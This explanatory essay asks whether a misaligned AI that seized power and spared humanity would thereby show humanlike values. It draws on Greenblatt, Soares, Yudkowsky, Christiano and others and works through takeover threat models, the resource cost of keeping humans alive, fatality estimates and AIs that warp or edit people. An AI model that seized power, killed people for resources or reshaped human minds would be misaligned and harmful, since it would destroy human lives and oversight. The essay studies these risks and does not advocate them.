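# What a Misaligned AI's Sparing of Humanity Would Say About Its Other Values

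## What sparing humanity would mean and what it would cost an AI

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems with goals nobody intended gain effectively all power over the future of the civilisation that began on Earth. Researchers in AI safety disagree about whether humans would survive one. Some think many people probably would, because an AI with that much power could keep humans alive while giving up almost nothing. If they are right, another question is what the AI's choice to let people live would reveal about its plans for everything else.

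Just after such a takeover, people still live on Earth but cannot remove the AI, which is about to launch probes that will eventually reach billions of galaxies. Nobody can tell what it intends to build there. People might infer from their own survival that the AI must value some of what humans value, and so will probably build something worth having. Whether that inference holds depends on why the AI spared them and how much it gave up to do so.

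### The terms

A *misaligned AI* pursues goals that its developers did not intend and would reject. In an *AI takeover*, one or more misaligned AIs end up with effectively all power over the future of Earth-originating civilisation. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, narrows both definitions. It does not count an AI as misaligned if some other group of humans controls it, or count it as takeover when AIs acquire power from humans through deals that the AIs largely keep.

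*Sparing* means that after a takeover the AI keeps existing humans alive, or lets them live, when it could have killed them or let them die. Greenblatt counts a person as dead if the AI has altered them, without informed consent, into someone with wildly different preferences. He counts an *upload*, a digital copy of a person's brain that runs as software, as survival if the person agrees to it or would be fine with it on reflection, and as death otherwise.

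The *cosmic endowment* is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach and use. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates its physical limit as a sphere around Earth with a radius of 16.5 billion light years, containing about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10²¹ stars. Because the expansion of space is speeding up, nothing that leaves Earth today can ever get past that edge, even at the speed of light. Ships travelling at a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter.

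An agent's *terminal values* are the things it wants for their own sake, and its *instrumental values* are the things it wants only as a means to something else. Horses illustrate the difference. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, making a related point in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), observes that the horse population fell dramatically once people had cars. Most owners had valued horses instrumentally, as transport. The horses that remain are there because some people enjoy having them.

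### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

After a takeover, an AI would have little use for humans, much as people had little use for horses once they had cars. Soares argues that an AI with no fondness for humans would end up killing them all, even if it didn't hate them. An AI with almost any large project wants energy and matter, and it wants them soon, because the longer it waits, the fewer galaxies it can reach. The living things on Earth's surface hold a lot of chemical energy. The Sun holds vastly more, but the AI can harvest both, and the biosphere is worth harvesting as long as it yields more energy than the harvest takes. Even if the AI ignored living things and just enclosed the Sun in a shell of solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze.

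Soares adds that an AI might also kill humanity because people who have just built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a real rival. He thinks killing everyone would be easier for the AI than watching them all forever.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied under the post. He agreed that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but thought ordinary industrial by-products would ruin the climate well before a Dyson sphere mattered. He gave little weight to the fear of a rival, at least for a very powerful AI, because he thought even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to make the chance of serious trouble from humans less than one in a billion. Greenblatt also expects industrial growth to kill humans by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans or by taking the planet apart for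 material.

There is fair agreement about an AI that is completely indifferent and wants to grow. Soares said explicitly that his post covered only that case. People still disagree about whether a misaligned AI would be completely indifferent, and the answer depends on very small numbers.

### The price of sparing

An AI that keeps people alive mainly loses time. It must slow or reroute its early growth so that the heat doesn't kill them, and the part of the universe it can reach shrinks during the delay.

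Ord's figures let one put a price on the delay. The radius of the reachable sphere shrinks by about one light year per year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of the volume lost each year is about three times one part in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord rounds this to one in 5 billion, an average of about three galaxies a year. The share hardly changes for slower ships, since their smaller sphere shrinks in proportion. On the rounded figure:

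| Length of delay | Share of the endowment lost |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 part in a billion |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion |
| 2 days | about 1 part in a trillion |

Christiano guessed that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humans, and that keeping Earth livable would slow it by "more like a month than a year". The two guesses are consistent, since the loss from a month's delay falls within that range.

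How much an AI would give up to spare humanity depends on how much it preserves, and Greenblatt describes a range of options. Preserving Earth, by avoiding catastrophic damage to the environment, would take the most, but he thinks that is still probably less than a billionth of long-run resources. Letting the oceans boil while keeping people physically alive in shelters would take less. He thinks it would delay the AI's expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Scanning people's brains and keeping only the uploads would take the least, roughly a trillionth of long-run resources or less.

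In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt explained how the shelters might work. The AI grows at full speed until it has enough industry to build them. It then builds them, pauses as needed while it moves everyone in, and finishes the expansion. The pause accounts for nearly everything the AI gives up. Looking after people forever adds almost nothing, and Greenblatt reckons that even giving humanity an entire star would be a far smaller sacrifice than the delay. He also conceded that uploading involves a delay, for finding and scanning everyone, so the gap between sheltering people and uploading them may be smaller than it looks.

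While the AI still has only one star to work with, the sacrifice can also be measured in sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, calculates that leaving a gap for Earth in a Dyson sphere would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. The gap would also take some engineering. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that collectors closer to the Sun naturally orbit faster than Earth, so a gap that keeps pace with Earth is hard to arrange, and that waste heat from the collectors could cook the planet unless the AI aimed it elsewhere. Keeping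 the people themselves fed and warm would take far less energy. Eight billion humans at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output.

### Why weak motives could decide the matter

An AI would not need to care much about humans to spare them, because doing so would take so little of its resources. Christiano notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on minor concerns, from preserving the environment to respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. If an AI's motives are roughly as messy, even a faint preference for or against humans would outweigh the gain from a slightly faster start.

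Yudkowsky and Soares accept that sparing humanity would take few of an AI's resources, but they deny that this is much reason to expect it. Yudkowsky's point about Arnault is that he will not send the $77. In their supplement they add that most people never feed the nearest anthill, though the sugar would cost them next to nothing. People spend even a small sum only on what they want more than anything else it would buy. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI is unlikely to care about humans even slightly, and Soares has said that producing one that does is almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

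A commenter on Greenblatt's essay objected that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a slight share of one's resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents fills the whole pantry with peaches, rather than setting aside one per cent of it for apples. An AI could likewise prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical universe without them, and still kill everyone, because a month's delay would lose it about a quarter of a galaxy, which it values more. One should expect this behaviour from an AI whose values are *scope-sensitive*, meaning that twice as much of a good thing is about twice as good to it, however much it already has.

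Greenblatt replied that he meant the sort of caring that makes an agent willing to give up a billionth of what it has, even after it learns how rich it is. He suggested that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. That seems right about people, but whether it carries over to AIs is unsettled, and another commenter thought it very unlikely. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, says that the relative loss from delay is what matters, but he is advising humanity on whether to hurry into space, and an AI need not measure losses the same way. So "almost free" holds only for an AI that measures losses as a share of its resources. An AI that counts galaxies would lose a lot from the same month's delay, and it would need a much stronger attachment to humans to accept that loss.

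Greenblatt lists other ways a small motive to spare humanity could fail. The AI might be impatient, and so mind a month's delay now far more than losing a small part of the distant future. Several AIs might be racing each other, so that any that stopped to build shelters would fall behind. Christiano considered such conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because saving a few days can benefit one faction greatly even when it would barely benefit a whole society. The AI might also never get round to acting on the motive, as human organisations rarely get round to their smallest priorities.

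### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt calls his essay "pretty low-effort notes", and its numbers are guesses. They are still useful because he shows how they relate to each other. He assumes in all of them that a takeover has happened.

He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%. The motive can be the AI's own, or other powerful beings can give it an incentive. He thinks there is about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough, for reasons like those above, which leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and suffices. He also gives perhaps a 30% chance to a large motive, one strong enough that the AI would devote more than a thousandth of its resources to it, which would overcome most of the obstacles. After some adjustments, he arrives at about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a high fraction of people,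 including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

An AI might also actively want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to death, and he puts the chance of extinction by this route at about 4%. It might also kill people to win or keep power. If industrial growth does not wipe everyone out, he expects such killings to claim about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. Overall, he estimates about a 25% chance of human extinction. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, so the expected death toll is around half of everyone now alive.

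Greenblatt later became a little less optimistic. He put about 35% on AIs caring enough, for their own reasons, to devote more than one part in 10 billion of their resources to human survival, which is enough for about six months of delay by Ord's figures. He put about 75% on trade making this worthwhile, provided that the AIs care about trade with agents they cannot communicate with and that nobody outbids those who want humans to survive. Others are much more pessimistic. One reader of the original essay put at most 10 to 15% on an AI having any such reason.

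The gap between 85% and 30% implies that, if Greenblatt is roughly right, most AIs with any motive to spare people have only a small one. Even if an AI would give up a thousandth of the endowment to spare people, some 60 million times what it would lose from a month's delay, that would leave open what it would do with the other 999 thousandths.

### Four explanations and a rule of evidence

Why, then, might an AI spare people? There are four main explanations:

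- The AI has broadly humanlike values, so that its care for the humans on Earth is one part of an outlook that also shapes its plans for the galaxies.
- The AI has a narrow care for existing humans, a terminal concern that has no bearing on what it does anywhere else.
- The AI spares people for trade or out of caution, because living humans might earn it something from other powerful agents or protect it from them.
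- The AI respects agents that already exist and leaves them alone, whether or not it shares any of their goals.

Only the first gives much reason to expect that the AI will build things humans would value across the universe.

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more probable under the first. Suppose a developer clears a building site but leaves one old oak standing. This is evidence that the developer loves trees rather than fears a council fine only if tree-lovers leave oaks standing more often than people who fear fines do. If both nearly always leave them, the oak doesn't show which kind of developer this is. But it is still evidence that the developer had some reason to keep the tree.

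Human survival is similar evidence. It would be improbable if the AI were completely indifferent to people, so it counts against indifference. Each of the four other explanations makes survival likely, largely because sparing people takes so few resources. If it had required half the cosmic endowment, only an AI with a very strong attachment to people would have done it, and the survivors could have concluded a great deal about its values. But for an AI that measures losses as a share of everything it can reach, a weak motive of any of the four kinds can be enough to justify a month's delay. How far survival should still shift the odds depends on how probable each explanation was to begin with and how reliably each would have led the AI to spare people. Survivors could infer somewhat more from a kind of sparing that required more resources, since an AI that left the oceans and forests alone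 may have given up hundreds of times what it would need to keep everyone as uploads. But even leaving the Earth intact probably takes less than a billionth of the resources it can reach.

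## The view that care for humans points to broadly humanlike values

The argument that human survival suggests a good future for the rest of the universe assumes both that a misaligned AI would still care a little about people and that whatever made it care also shaped its larger projects. Few people defend both claims. Paul Christiano has made the fullest case that an AI might care a little, but he doesn't think it follows that the AI would do anything good with the rest of the universe.

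### A trace of kindness

Christiano made his case in a 2023 written exchange with Soares. He defined *kindness* as giving some weight to what existing weak agents want. (Soares preferred *pseudokindness* because he thought the ordinary word had too many other connotations.) For example, Christiano thinks people care a little that actual cows get what they want. If people only liked how cows look, they could do better by manufacturing objects that look even more pleasingly like cows. He measures an agent's kindness by the share of its resources it would devote to helping weak agents get what they want.

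Christiano thinks humanity as a whole scores well above one part in a million on that measure. People do kill cows to get something else they want, but he doubts that they would do it for an arbitrarily small gain. Since sparing humanity might take only a trillionth of an AI's resources, an AI could be a million times less kind than people and still let them live. Christiano took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% sure that AIs would fall below even a trillionth. He found that confidence odd, since the only smart minds anyone has observed are so far above that level.

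He also thinks that messy values make some kindness more likely. People want many loosely connected things, and if an AI does too, it has more chances of having a kind motive. Suppose, for illustration, that any given motive has a one in a thousand chance of being kind. An AI with ten independent motives would have about a 1% chance of having at least one kind motive. With a thousand independent motives, the chance would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. But if the motives weren't independent, and either all thousand were kind or none were, the chance would still be one in a thousand.

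Christiano sees almost no pressure for training to remove a kind motive once it has appeared. An AI that would give up a trillionth of its resources for weak agents performs practically as well as one that would give up nothing, so training would hardly favor the second. Whether such a slight motive survives then depends on quirks of how these minds form, which he thinks nobody understands well enough to be confident either way.

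Some features of AI training might encourage kindness. Developers train language models to imitate people, who are mostly at least a little kind. Being kind to humans also helps a model do well in training, and users expect models to be kind. Christiano thinks that similar but weaker pressures were enough to make humans kind, and that humans stayed kind in circumstances very different from the ones they evolved in.

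He accepted that opposing arguments could lower the chance that an AI would show people a little kindness to about 50%, or somewhat less, but said that "~0% seems like a joke". He was talking only about whether an AI would be so indifferent to people that it used them for their atoms. An AI might still have other preferences about people that were incompatible with their survival, or might kill them in a conflict. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

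### His answers to the objections

One objection compares the argument to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the hole. Humans ask whether AIs will be kind because humans happen to be kind, and they may overrate the trait only because it is theirs. Christiano thinks this would be a fair complaint about art, since people wonder whether AIs will like art because people like it, and a species with other tastes would ask about something else. But any species that builds a powerful AI has reason to ask whether the AI will kill it, so humans would have reason to ask even if they weren't kind.

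That seems right to me as a reply to the sharpshooter objection, though it still leaves only one observation.

One case is good evidence against the claim that kindness almost never arises, but only weak evidence that it usually does. To check his understanding, Soares summarised the argument as starting with an estimate near 50%, which further considerations could lower to perhaps 10% but not to 0.1%.

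Other objections treat human kindness as an accident, perhaps a misfiring of the instinct to look after relatives and babies, or a result of the genome being too small to specify more than a crude sort of sympathy. Christiano replies that people can easily tell relatives from strangers and the weak from the strong, yet they still care a little about weak strangers. AI training also has misfirings and crudeness, and he has seen no good argument that only the human kind produces kindness. He responds similarly to the suggestion that kindness comes from the moral norms of people who live together. Kindness extends to creatures that never helped make those norms, so anyone who thinks AIs can't acquire it needs a more detailed theory.

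Yudkowsky listed about ten contingent facts that helped make humans kind. For example, people needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of them, and used empathy to predict each other. He concluded that a very different process was unlikely to produce the same result. Christiano thinks the list supports the opposite conclusion. Kindness would be rare if it needed all ten facts at once, but each fact seems to add some kindness by itself. Other minds will have their own mix of such facts, and the highs and lows of many separate influences tend to average out. A longer list therefore gives less reason to think that humans are unusually kind.

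Christiano found one objection compelling. Evolution shaped human motives while people were still fairly dumb. If it had continued after they became smart enough to work out when kindness benefited them, it might eventually have removed the kindness, and developers do keep training AIs as they become smarter. Christiano answers that continued training would remove kindness only if kindness made an AI do worse in training, but he concedes that an AI would eventually stop being kind if developers trained it long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious liability. So his case is weaker for an AI that spends most of its training in ruthless competition.

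Another participant, Oliver Habryka, doubted that concern for whichever beings happen to exist would survive long reflection by a much more powerful mind. Christiano replied that he didn't expect people to abandon 99% of their kindness after reflection. His reply offers some reassurance about people, but less about AIs. Soares worried instead that an AI could try to satisfy people's preferences in a way that ruined them. Christiano thought ordinary people helping a weaker species would ask its members what they wanted and would try something else if they hated the help.

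### From people to galaxies

Christiano did not mean any of this to show that an AI takeover would turn out well. He called handing over the universe "a really weighty decision" even if everyone survives. He agreed with Soares that intelligence doesn't automatically produce broad moral concern, and only wanted to separate that point from the claim that AIs would have no kindness at all.

He had been sceptical about AI successors for years. In 2018 he wrote that people who trust an AI to do something worthwhile with the universe are thinking of it as a child. He thought a corporation was an equally accurate comparison, and imagined an "automated PepsiCo" spreading through space and pursuing some strange equivalent of profit. Such an AI could be slightly kind, leave the Earth alone, and still fill the galaxies with things that nobody on Earth would value.

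In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett quotes that passage and disagrees with it. He expects developers to keep training AIs largely on human data, which is full of human ideas about what is valuable. Those ideas will probably strongly shape what the AIs want, so he expects even an unaligned AI to have preferences similar, but not identical, to human ones.

Tom Davidson goes further in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025), an essay that the research organisation Forethought republished. He argues that the world divides naturally into high-level concepts that both humans and AIs learn, so he doubts that an AI would end up caring about something utterly alien. He also thinks developers will try hard to make AIs care about the good ones among the things that humans recognise, and will largely succeed. He expects that even an AI that seized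 power would pursue "human-recognisable and broadly good-by-human-lights goals". A takeover would suggest that some of the training had failed, which makes such goals somewhat less likely, but Davidson thinks developers could fail to make an AI obedient and still give it decent values.

Davidson considers whether an AI's values will change beyond recognition as it learns more. A thousand years ago, for example, many people might have said that God was the only good, a view that did not survive later intellectual progress. He thinks people make too much of this worry, because human values would also keep changing if humans stayed in charge. That is a fair point about change in general, but it doesn't show that human and AI values would change in the same direction.

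Vladimir Nesov agrees about the influence of human data but expects much less to come of it. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025), he suggests that training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might leave AIs with at least a slight regard for human welfare. He compares this to how people would probably feel about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. They wouldn't want it to die out or suffer if they could prevent that safely and with very few resources. One reader objected that people have often treated other species and indigenous peoples terribly, so human data is a poor source of restraint. Another replied that people do put some effort into saving endangered species, and that a similar fraction of an AI's resources would be enough to save humanity.

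But Nesov thinks humanity, like his octopuses, would get only a tiny sliver of the cosmic endowment. He thinks a superintelligence that had decided to keep humanity could give people about as good a life as that share of matter allowed. They could never grow into minds as powerful as the AIs in charge, and in the very distant future, as usable energy ran out, their small share would limit how long their civilisation could last. If the AIs kept their own values from drifting, their slight regard for people could last indefinitely without growing stronger.

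### The common cause

One can combine Nesov's account of where an AI's regard for people comes from with Davidson's view of its larger goals. If training on human data produced both the regard and the goals, then finding one would make the other more likely, even though neither causes the other. Similarly, a colleague who knows a Finnish lullaby is more likely to be able to follow the news in Finnish, because a Finnish childhood would explain both.

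How much more likely depends on how often the first trait turns up without the shared source. Write C for the case where human data deeply shaped the AI's terminal values, K for the AI caring about people, and G for its having humanlike aims on a large scale. If learning K adds nothing about G once one knows whether C is true, then:

P(G | K) = P(C | K) × P(G | C) + P(not C | K) × P(G | not C)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose C has a 30% chance of being true. If C is true, the AI has a 90% chance of caring about people and a 60% chance of having humanlike aims. If C is false, the chance of humanlike aims is 5%. Before anyone learns whether the AI cares about people, the chance of humanlike aims is 21.5%. The table shows how much learning that the AI does care raises this figure.

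| Chance that the AI cares about people if C is false | Chance that C is true, given that it cares | Chance of humanlike aims, given that it cares |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 49% |
| 30% | 56% | 36% |
| 80% | 33% | 23% |

In the top row, care for people is rare without deep human influence, so finding it more than doubles the chance of humanlike aims. In the bottom row, most AIs care about people even without that influence, so finding that this one does changes the chance very little.

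This is in tension with Christiano's argument, because several of his reasons for expecting a little kindness have nothing to do with human data. If training rarely removes a trace of kindness, and each extra motive is another chance for one to appear, then many AIs will be slightly kind for reasons that give no evidence about their other aims. That shifts the numbers towards the bottom row, and only his point about AIs learning from people shifts them towards the top.

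The two arguments also depend on opposite assumptions about how an AI's motives are related. Messy values give the most chances for kindness when the motives are independent, as in the example of the thousand motives, whereas the common-cause argument requires them to occur together. An AI's values could be somewhere in between, but the more someone relies on independence to show that AIs will probably care about people, the less they can infer from that care about an AI's other values.

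### What the inference still needs

Davidson's point about shared concepts only partly supports the step from human data to humanlike aims. John David Pressman describes some evidence for that point in *Varieties of Doom*. Different AI models seem to learn similar internal representations of the world, even when trained on different tasks or kinds of data. The match is close enough that researchers can translate between some models' representations without any matching pairs to learn from. Pressman thinks this undermines the old picture of AI minds as arbitrary draws from a vast space of possible minds.

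But he adds that models can share a picture of the world and still put it to different uses. A vast range of goals remains possible, including worthless ones. A poacher may know as much about deer as a gamekeeper does. Barnett also concedes that an AI could pick up human concepts without human preferences. An automated PepsiCo, for example, would understand the human concept of profit very well. So the inference needs evidence that training that makes an AI care about people also tends to improve its other goals, and shared concepts alone don't provide that evidence. Experiments on language models can test for this link more directly.

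It also matters which human values an AI would pick up. A commenter asked Christiano why an AI with a trillionth part of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth part of some nastier human preference, such as enjoying the suffering of its enemies. Human writing contains plenty of both. Christiano answered that he couldn't see what an AI would gain from spite during training, so he expected much less selection for it than there had been in humans. His answer is reassuring about spite, but it weakens the common-cause argument. If training keeps or discards human traits depending on how useful they are to the AI during training, an AI could keep its concern for people and lose much else that people value.

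An AI might develop some of the traits people value for reasons unrelated to care for humans. Pressman says he would want AI successors to get bored, because a future that repeats one experience forever would be worth little. He expects that they probably will, since engineers have to stop AI agents from getting stuck in loops, and boredom can be seen as a way of doing that over longer periods. If he is right, an AI could be capable of boredom whether or not it cared about people, so its treatment of people would not show whether it had that trait.

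The biggest difficulty may be that different stages of training shape different parts of an AI's character, a problem the Forethought essay itself raises. Davidson bases much of his optimism on models that developers have trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. But he expects future AIs to get far more of their training in automated environments, where they write software or do research and a program scores the results. That sort of training rewards drives such as making steady progress, organising code well, using resources efficiently and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. He says an AI that took over with mainly those drives might use the future for something almost worthless from a human point of view.

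Davidson still expects such AIs to have had some training in being kind and honest, and so to create a lot of value even if they waste large parts of the future. A commenter on his original post thought his argument would hold if developers trained mostly on human data with a little human feedback, but not if they relied heavily on rewarding results. Another commenter replied that developers could still control an AI's values by controlling its training data. If the first commenter is right, an AI could get its regard for people from human writing and its plans for the galaxies from being rewarded for results, so its sparing people might be little evidence of what it would build.

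## The view that care for humans can be narrow or distorted

A misaligned AI could care about the people on Earth and still use the galaxies for nothing those people would value. Its care might stop at existing humans, or it might be so unlike human care that even the survivors would benefit little from it. Soares and Yudkowsky have made the fullest case for the second possibility. They expect an AI to have no regard for people, but add that even if it had a little, most versions of that regard would turn out badly.

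### Why one humane trait does not predict the rest

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, rejects the common view that alignment is a matter of degree, so that an AI that behaves well 95% of the time is about 95% nice and would give people a decent share of the universe after a takeover. It argues that an AI can behave well that often for many reasons, most of which have nothing to do with wanting people to flourish. Its behaviour in training also shows only what it does with the options it has there. A superintelligence would have vastly more options, and people would flourish only if flourishing people were part of the best outcome it could reach.

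They imagine an AI whose useful habits in training become terminal values, including something like curiosity and something like a wish to conserve things. Observers might call both drives humane. Once powerful, the AI might spend huge resources on its odd version of curiosity without being conscious of anything, while preserving humanity in a form it had altered to suit its preferences. Human conservationists might also alter what they preserve if they could, and many would happily remove the mosquitoes that kill children.

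People who survived under such an AI could see that it liked to conserve things. They would learn nothing from this about whether its curiosity resembled theirs, unless the same part of its training had produced both traits.

### Some human values, or all of them at low weight

Someone could accept this and still hope that if a thousandth of what the AI wants is what humans want, humans will get a thousandth of the universe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this could work only if the AI had the complete set of human values and gave them a low weight relative to its other aims. It would then carry out the human values properly once it had satisfied its other aims. If the AI had picked up only some human values, no part of its plans would serve the complete set, however much matter it spent on the ones it had.

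A toy model in *On the fragility of values* shows how much worse it could be for an AI to lack one human value than to have an extra, foreign one. Suppose a good future needs a hundred things, such as friendship, love and autonomy, and its score equals the lowest score among them. An AI that has all these values except autonomy leaves autonomy at zero, so the future scores zero. But an AI that has all hundred values, plus a foreign one worth at most one point, falls at most one point short of the best score.

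The result depends heavily on scoring a future by its lowest component. If people added the components up instead, losing one component in a hundred might do little harm. A commenter objected that an AI might produce some of the missing things as by-products, as industry produces carbon dioxide. The reply was that most things nobody tries to make don't get made.

Even the complete set at low weight guarantees a share only if the AI's other wants level off. Suppose the AI puts a fraction x of its resources towards human values, which have weight w, and the rest towards its own projects. If each doubling of resources is worth the same to it, it maximises

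w × ln(x) + (1 − w) × ln(1 − x)

and the best choice is x = w. A weight of one in a thousand then gets humans exactly a thousandth of the universe. If the AI's values are scope-sensitive, it maximises w × x + (1 − w) × (1 − x) instead. The best choice is then x = 0 for any weight below a half, and humans get nothing.

Yudkowsky and Soares use novelty as their example of a missing value. An AI with every human value except novelty might repeat the same best day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could load every other value could probably load that one too. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) quotes a later comment in which Yudkowsky says the book relies little on such near misses. Yudkowsky thinks present methods are too crude to come so close. He expects an AI to get some values roughly right for the situations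 it trained in, but expects something very different to satisfy those values best everywhere else.

The supplement allows that an AI could in principle be given the complete set of human values without a list of them, through a single goal that points to whatever people are trying to do, or would try to do if they were wiser. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is far beyond present methods. But Christiano's kindness, which gives some weight to what existing weak agents want, would be roughly this kind of goal. If training often produced a trace of it, an AI could treat people well without sharing their tastes. Soares objects that "what they want" can mean too many things.

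### The many kinds of pseudokindness

Soares agrees that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI with some form of pseudokindness would have the right form.

An AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences must decide whether to let it grow up, and the baby has no view on the matter. With adults, the AI could go by what they say they want, by what their choices suggest they want, or by what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, which Yudkowsky calls *coherent extrapolated volition*. Soares accepts that a superintelligence could work out which of these standards people would endorse on reflection, but he doubts that it would happen to care about that one.

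The book's supplement lists some of the possibilities:

| What the AI takes caring about people to mean | What could follow |
|---|---|
| Granting any wish, with no safeguards | Humanity ends the first time someone wishes for it |
| Granting wishes, but keeping people apart so that they can't kill each other | All but the most careful ruin their minds or lives |
| Satisfying every desire, including spite and revenge | The world fills with cruelty that people might have outgrown |
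| Governing by the values of the 2020s | People live under them for tens of thousands of years, however much wiser they become |
| Treating nearly all living things as people | Nematodes, the most numerous animals, get a paradise |
| Running everyone as uploads and then leaving them alone | The first to master the simulated world rule it forever |

Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They think people rarely imagine such outcomes because they mostly deal with other humans, who share so many of their assumptions that an innocent wish seldom goes badly wrong.

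The AI's other values could also distort its care. If it has a million preferences, and one is for free people to get what they want, the others may still affect which people it wants around. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore expect that an AI wanting to preserve humans would probably want to edit them.

In an earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Soares argues that human niceness depends on many details, such as how much of another person's goals to adopt, how long to stay patient, and how to guard against fakers. An AI could get the practical benefits of niceness without caring about anyone, for example by building a reputation for honesty. People may feel empathy because they model others with much the same mental machinery they use to model themselves. An AI built differently might imagine someone's pain without having anything in it that works like pain.

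These arguments show that an AI could care about people in many bad ways, but not that those ways are likely, because they give no evidence about which kinds of care training tends to produce. Carlsmith has some sympathy for the claim that good kinds of niceness are a narrow target, but he thinks it is an open question whether human niceness is so accidental.

### Whether humans are pseudokind themselves

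Christiano's argument relies on humans as the one known case of a smart mind with some kindness. Soares doubts that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He says he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of all the world's fish, but not if the same $5 could instead satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to grow into wiser creatures that understood friendship. He also guesses that if humans met a young alien species, they would teach it the meaning of friendship rather than simply fulfil its desires.

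By the same reasoning, an AI with some fondness for humans might always spend its trillionth on slightly different humans that it liked better.

This would weaken Christiano's evidence, though perhaps not by much, because Soares still describes a kind of care for existing creatures. The fish get what they wish for, along with some improvements they didn't ask for. Whether they would mind depends on how far the improvements went and whether anyone consulted them.

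### Asking first

Christiano thinks Soares has misjudged how helpers behave. He pictures a weaker species waiting for humans to arrive. Its members can communicate and have preferences about as consistent as human ones, and the humans have no reason to kill them. One member expects the humans to leave the species alone with a trillionth of the universe's resources. Another fears that the humans will impose changes on their society that are as bad as murder.

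Christiano thinks the second is probably wrong, since helpers who asked the creatures about a plan would drop it if the creatures hated it. He grants that some utilitarians might go ahead anyway, but he considers that an unusual feature of utilitarians. Trying to respect someone's preferences usually involves respecting their autonomy, and nobody needs a theory of a person's ideal volition to see that the person doesn't want to die.

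Soares replied that he worried more about help people would accept than help they would refuse. People's preferences are not very consistent, so they might agree to every step and still reach an outcome they would have rejected at the start. For example, teenagers often hold foolish philosophies, and some might commit to one permanently if they had the power. He thinks even well-meaning humans would struggle to give aliens power and wisdom in the right order.

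Another participant asked why the humans couldn't just leave the aliens alone if they were afraid of harming them. This is a good objection about survival, since an AI that cares only slightly about people has little reason to manage their lives. The objection is weaker if the AI has its own views about what people should be like.

The exchange changed Soares's mind slightly. He had mostly expected a misaligned AI to kill existing humans, but he came to think it might instead keep them and warp them in a direction it preferred. He thought fairly random drives might commonly produce preferences about existing agents, and that this plausibly supported at least a one in a thousand chance of such an outcome. He could believe that minds often come to want to grant people's wishes within a budget, but he was much more sceptical that they often come to want to do right by people in a way people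 would find reasonable.

Greenblatt's definition for Redwood Research counts severe warping of people's minds as death rather than sparing. Milder warping would leave people alive but make them worse judges of the AI. If it had shifted their tastes towards its own, they might find its plans for the galaxies wonderful, but their approval would be poor evidence that earlier humans would have agreed. Survivors who could tell that the AI had left their minds alone could infer more, because they could at least rule out the AIs that wanted to remake them.

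### Care for ideal beings

Habryka objects that even sincere care might not go to the people who exist. He suspects that after long reflection he himself would give no special weight to the people alive in 2022. He might care as much about minds that could exist, and prefer some of them to existing people.

Habryka thinks an AI that cared about something humanlike would probably care most about an ideal of its own. That ideal might exaggerate the features the AI had learned to respond to, roughly as a sweet exaggerates the features of fruit. He speculates that a language model's ideal human might be a mind far better than any person at producing internet text. The AI might still call such a mind human, but Habryka doubts that he would.

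Christiano described this as a utilitarian sort of impartiality between existing and possible creatures, and said it was rare outside utilitarian thought. Habryka said he meant something broader. His example was a person from long ago, who might be shocked to learn that future people would do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. Modern people do nothing for them because they stopped believing that these ideas described anything, not because they decided to be harsh. He thinks a superintelligence might likewise stop believing that "agent", "weak" and "preferences" describe anything.

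Greenblatt doubted that reflection would lead people to this. He thought most humans, and many aliens, would still want to keep existing beings alive if those beings wanted to go on living. He also expected many of them to make commitments before they had finished reflecting, so that their earlier preferences would keep some influence. Another participant argued that an AI with any kindness would steer its own development away from outcomes it could foresee and would be horrified by. This seems right for outcomes the AI can foresee, but Habryka's point is that concepts can change gradually without the change feeling like a loss at any stage.

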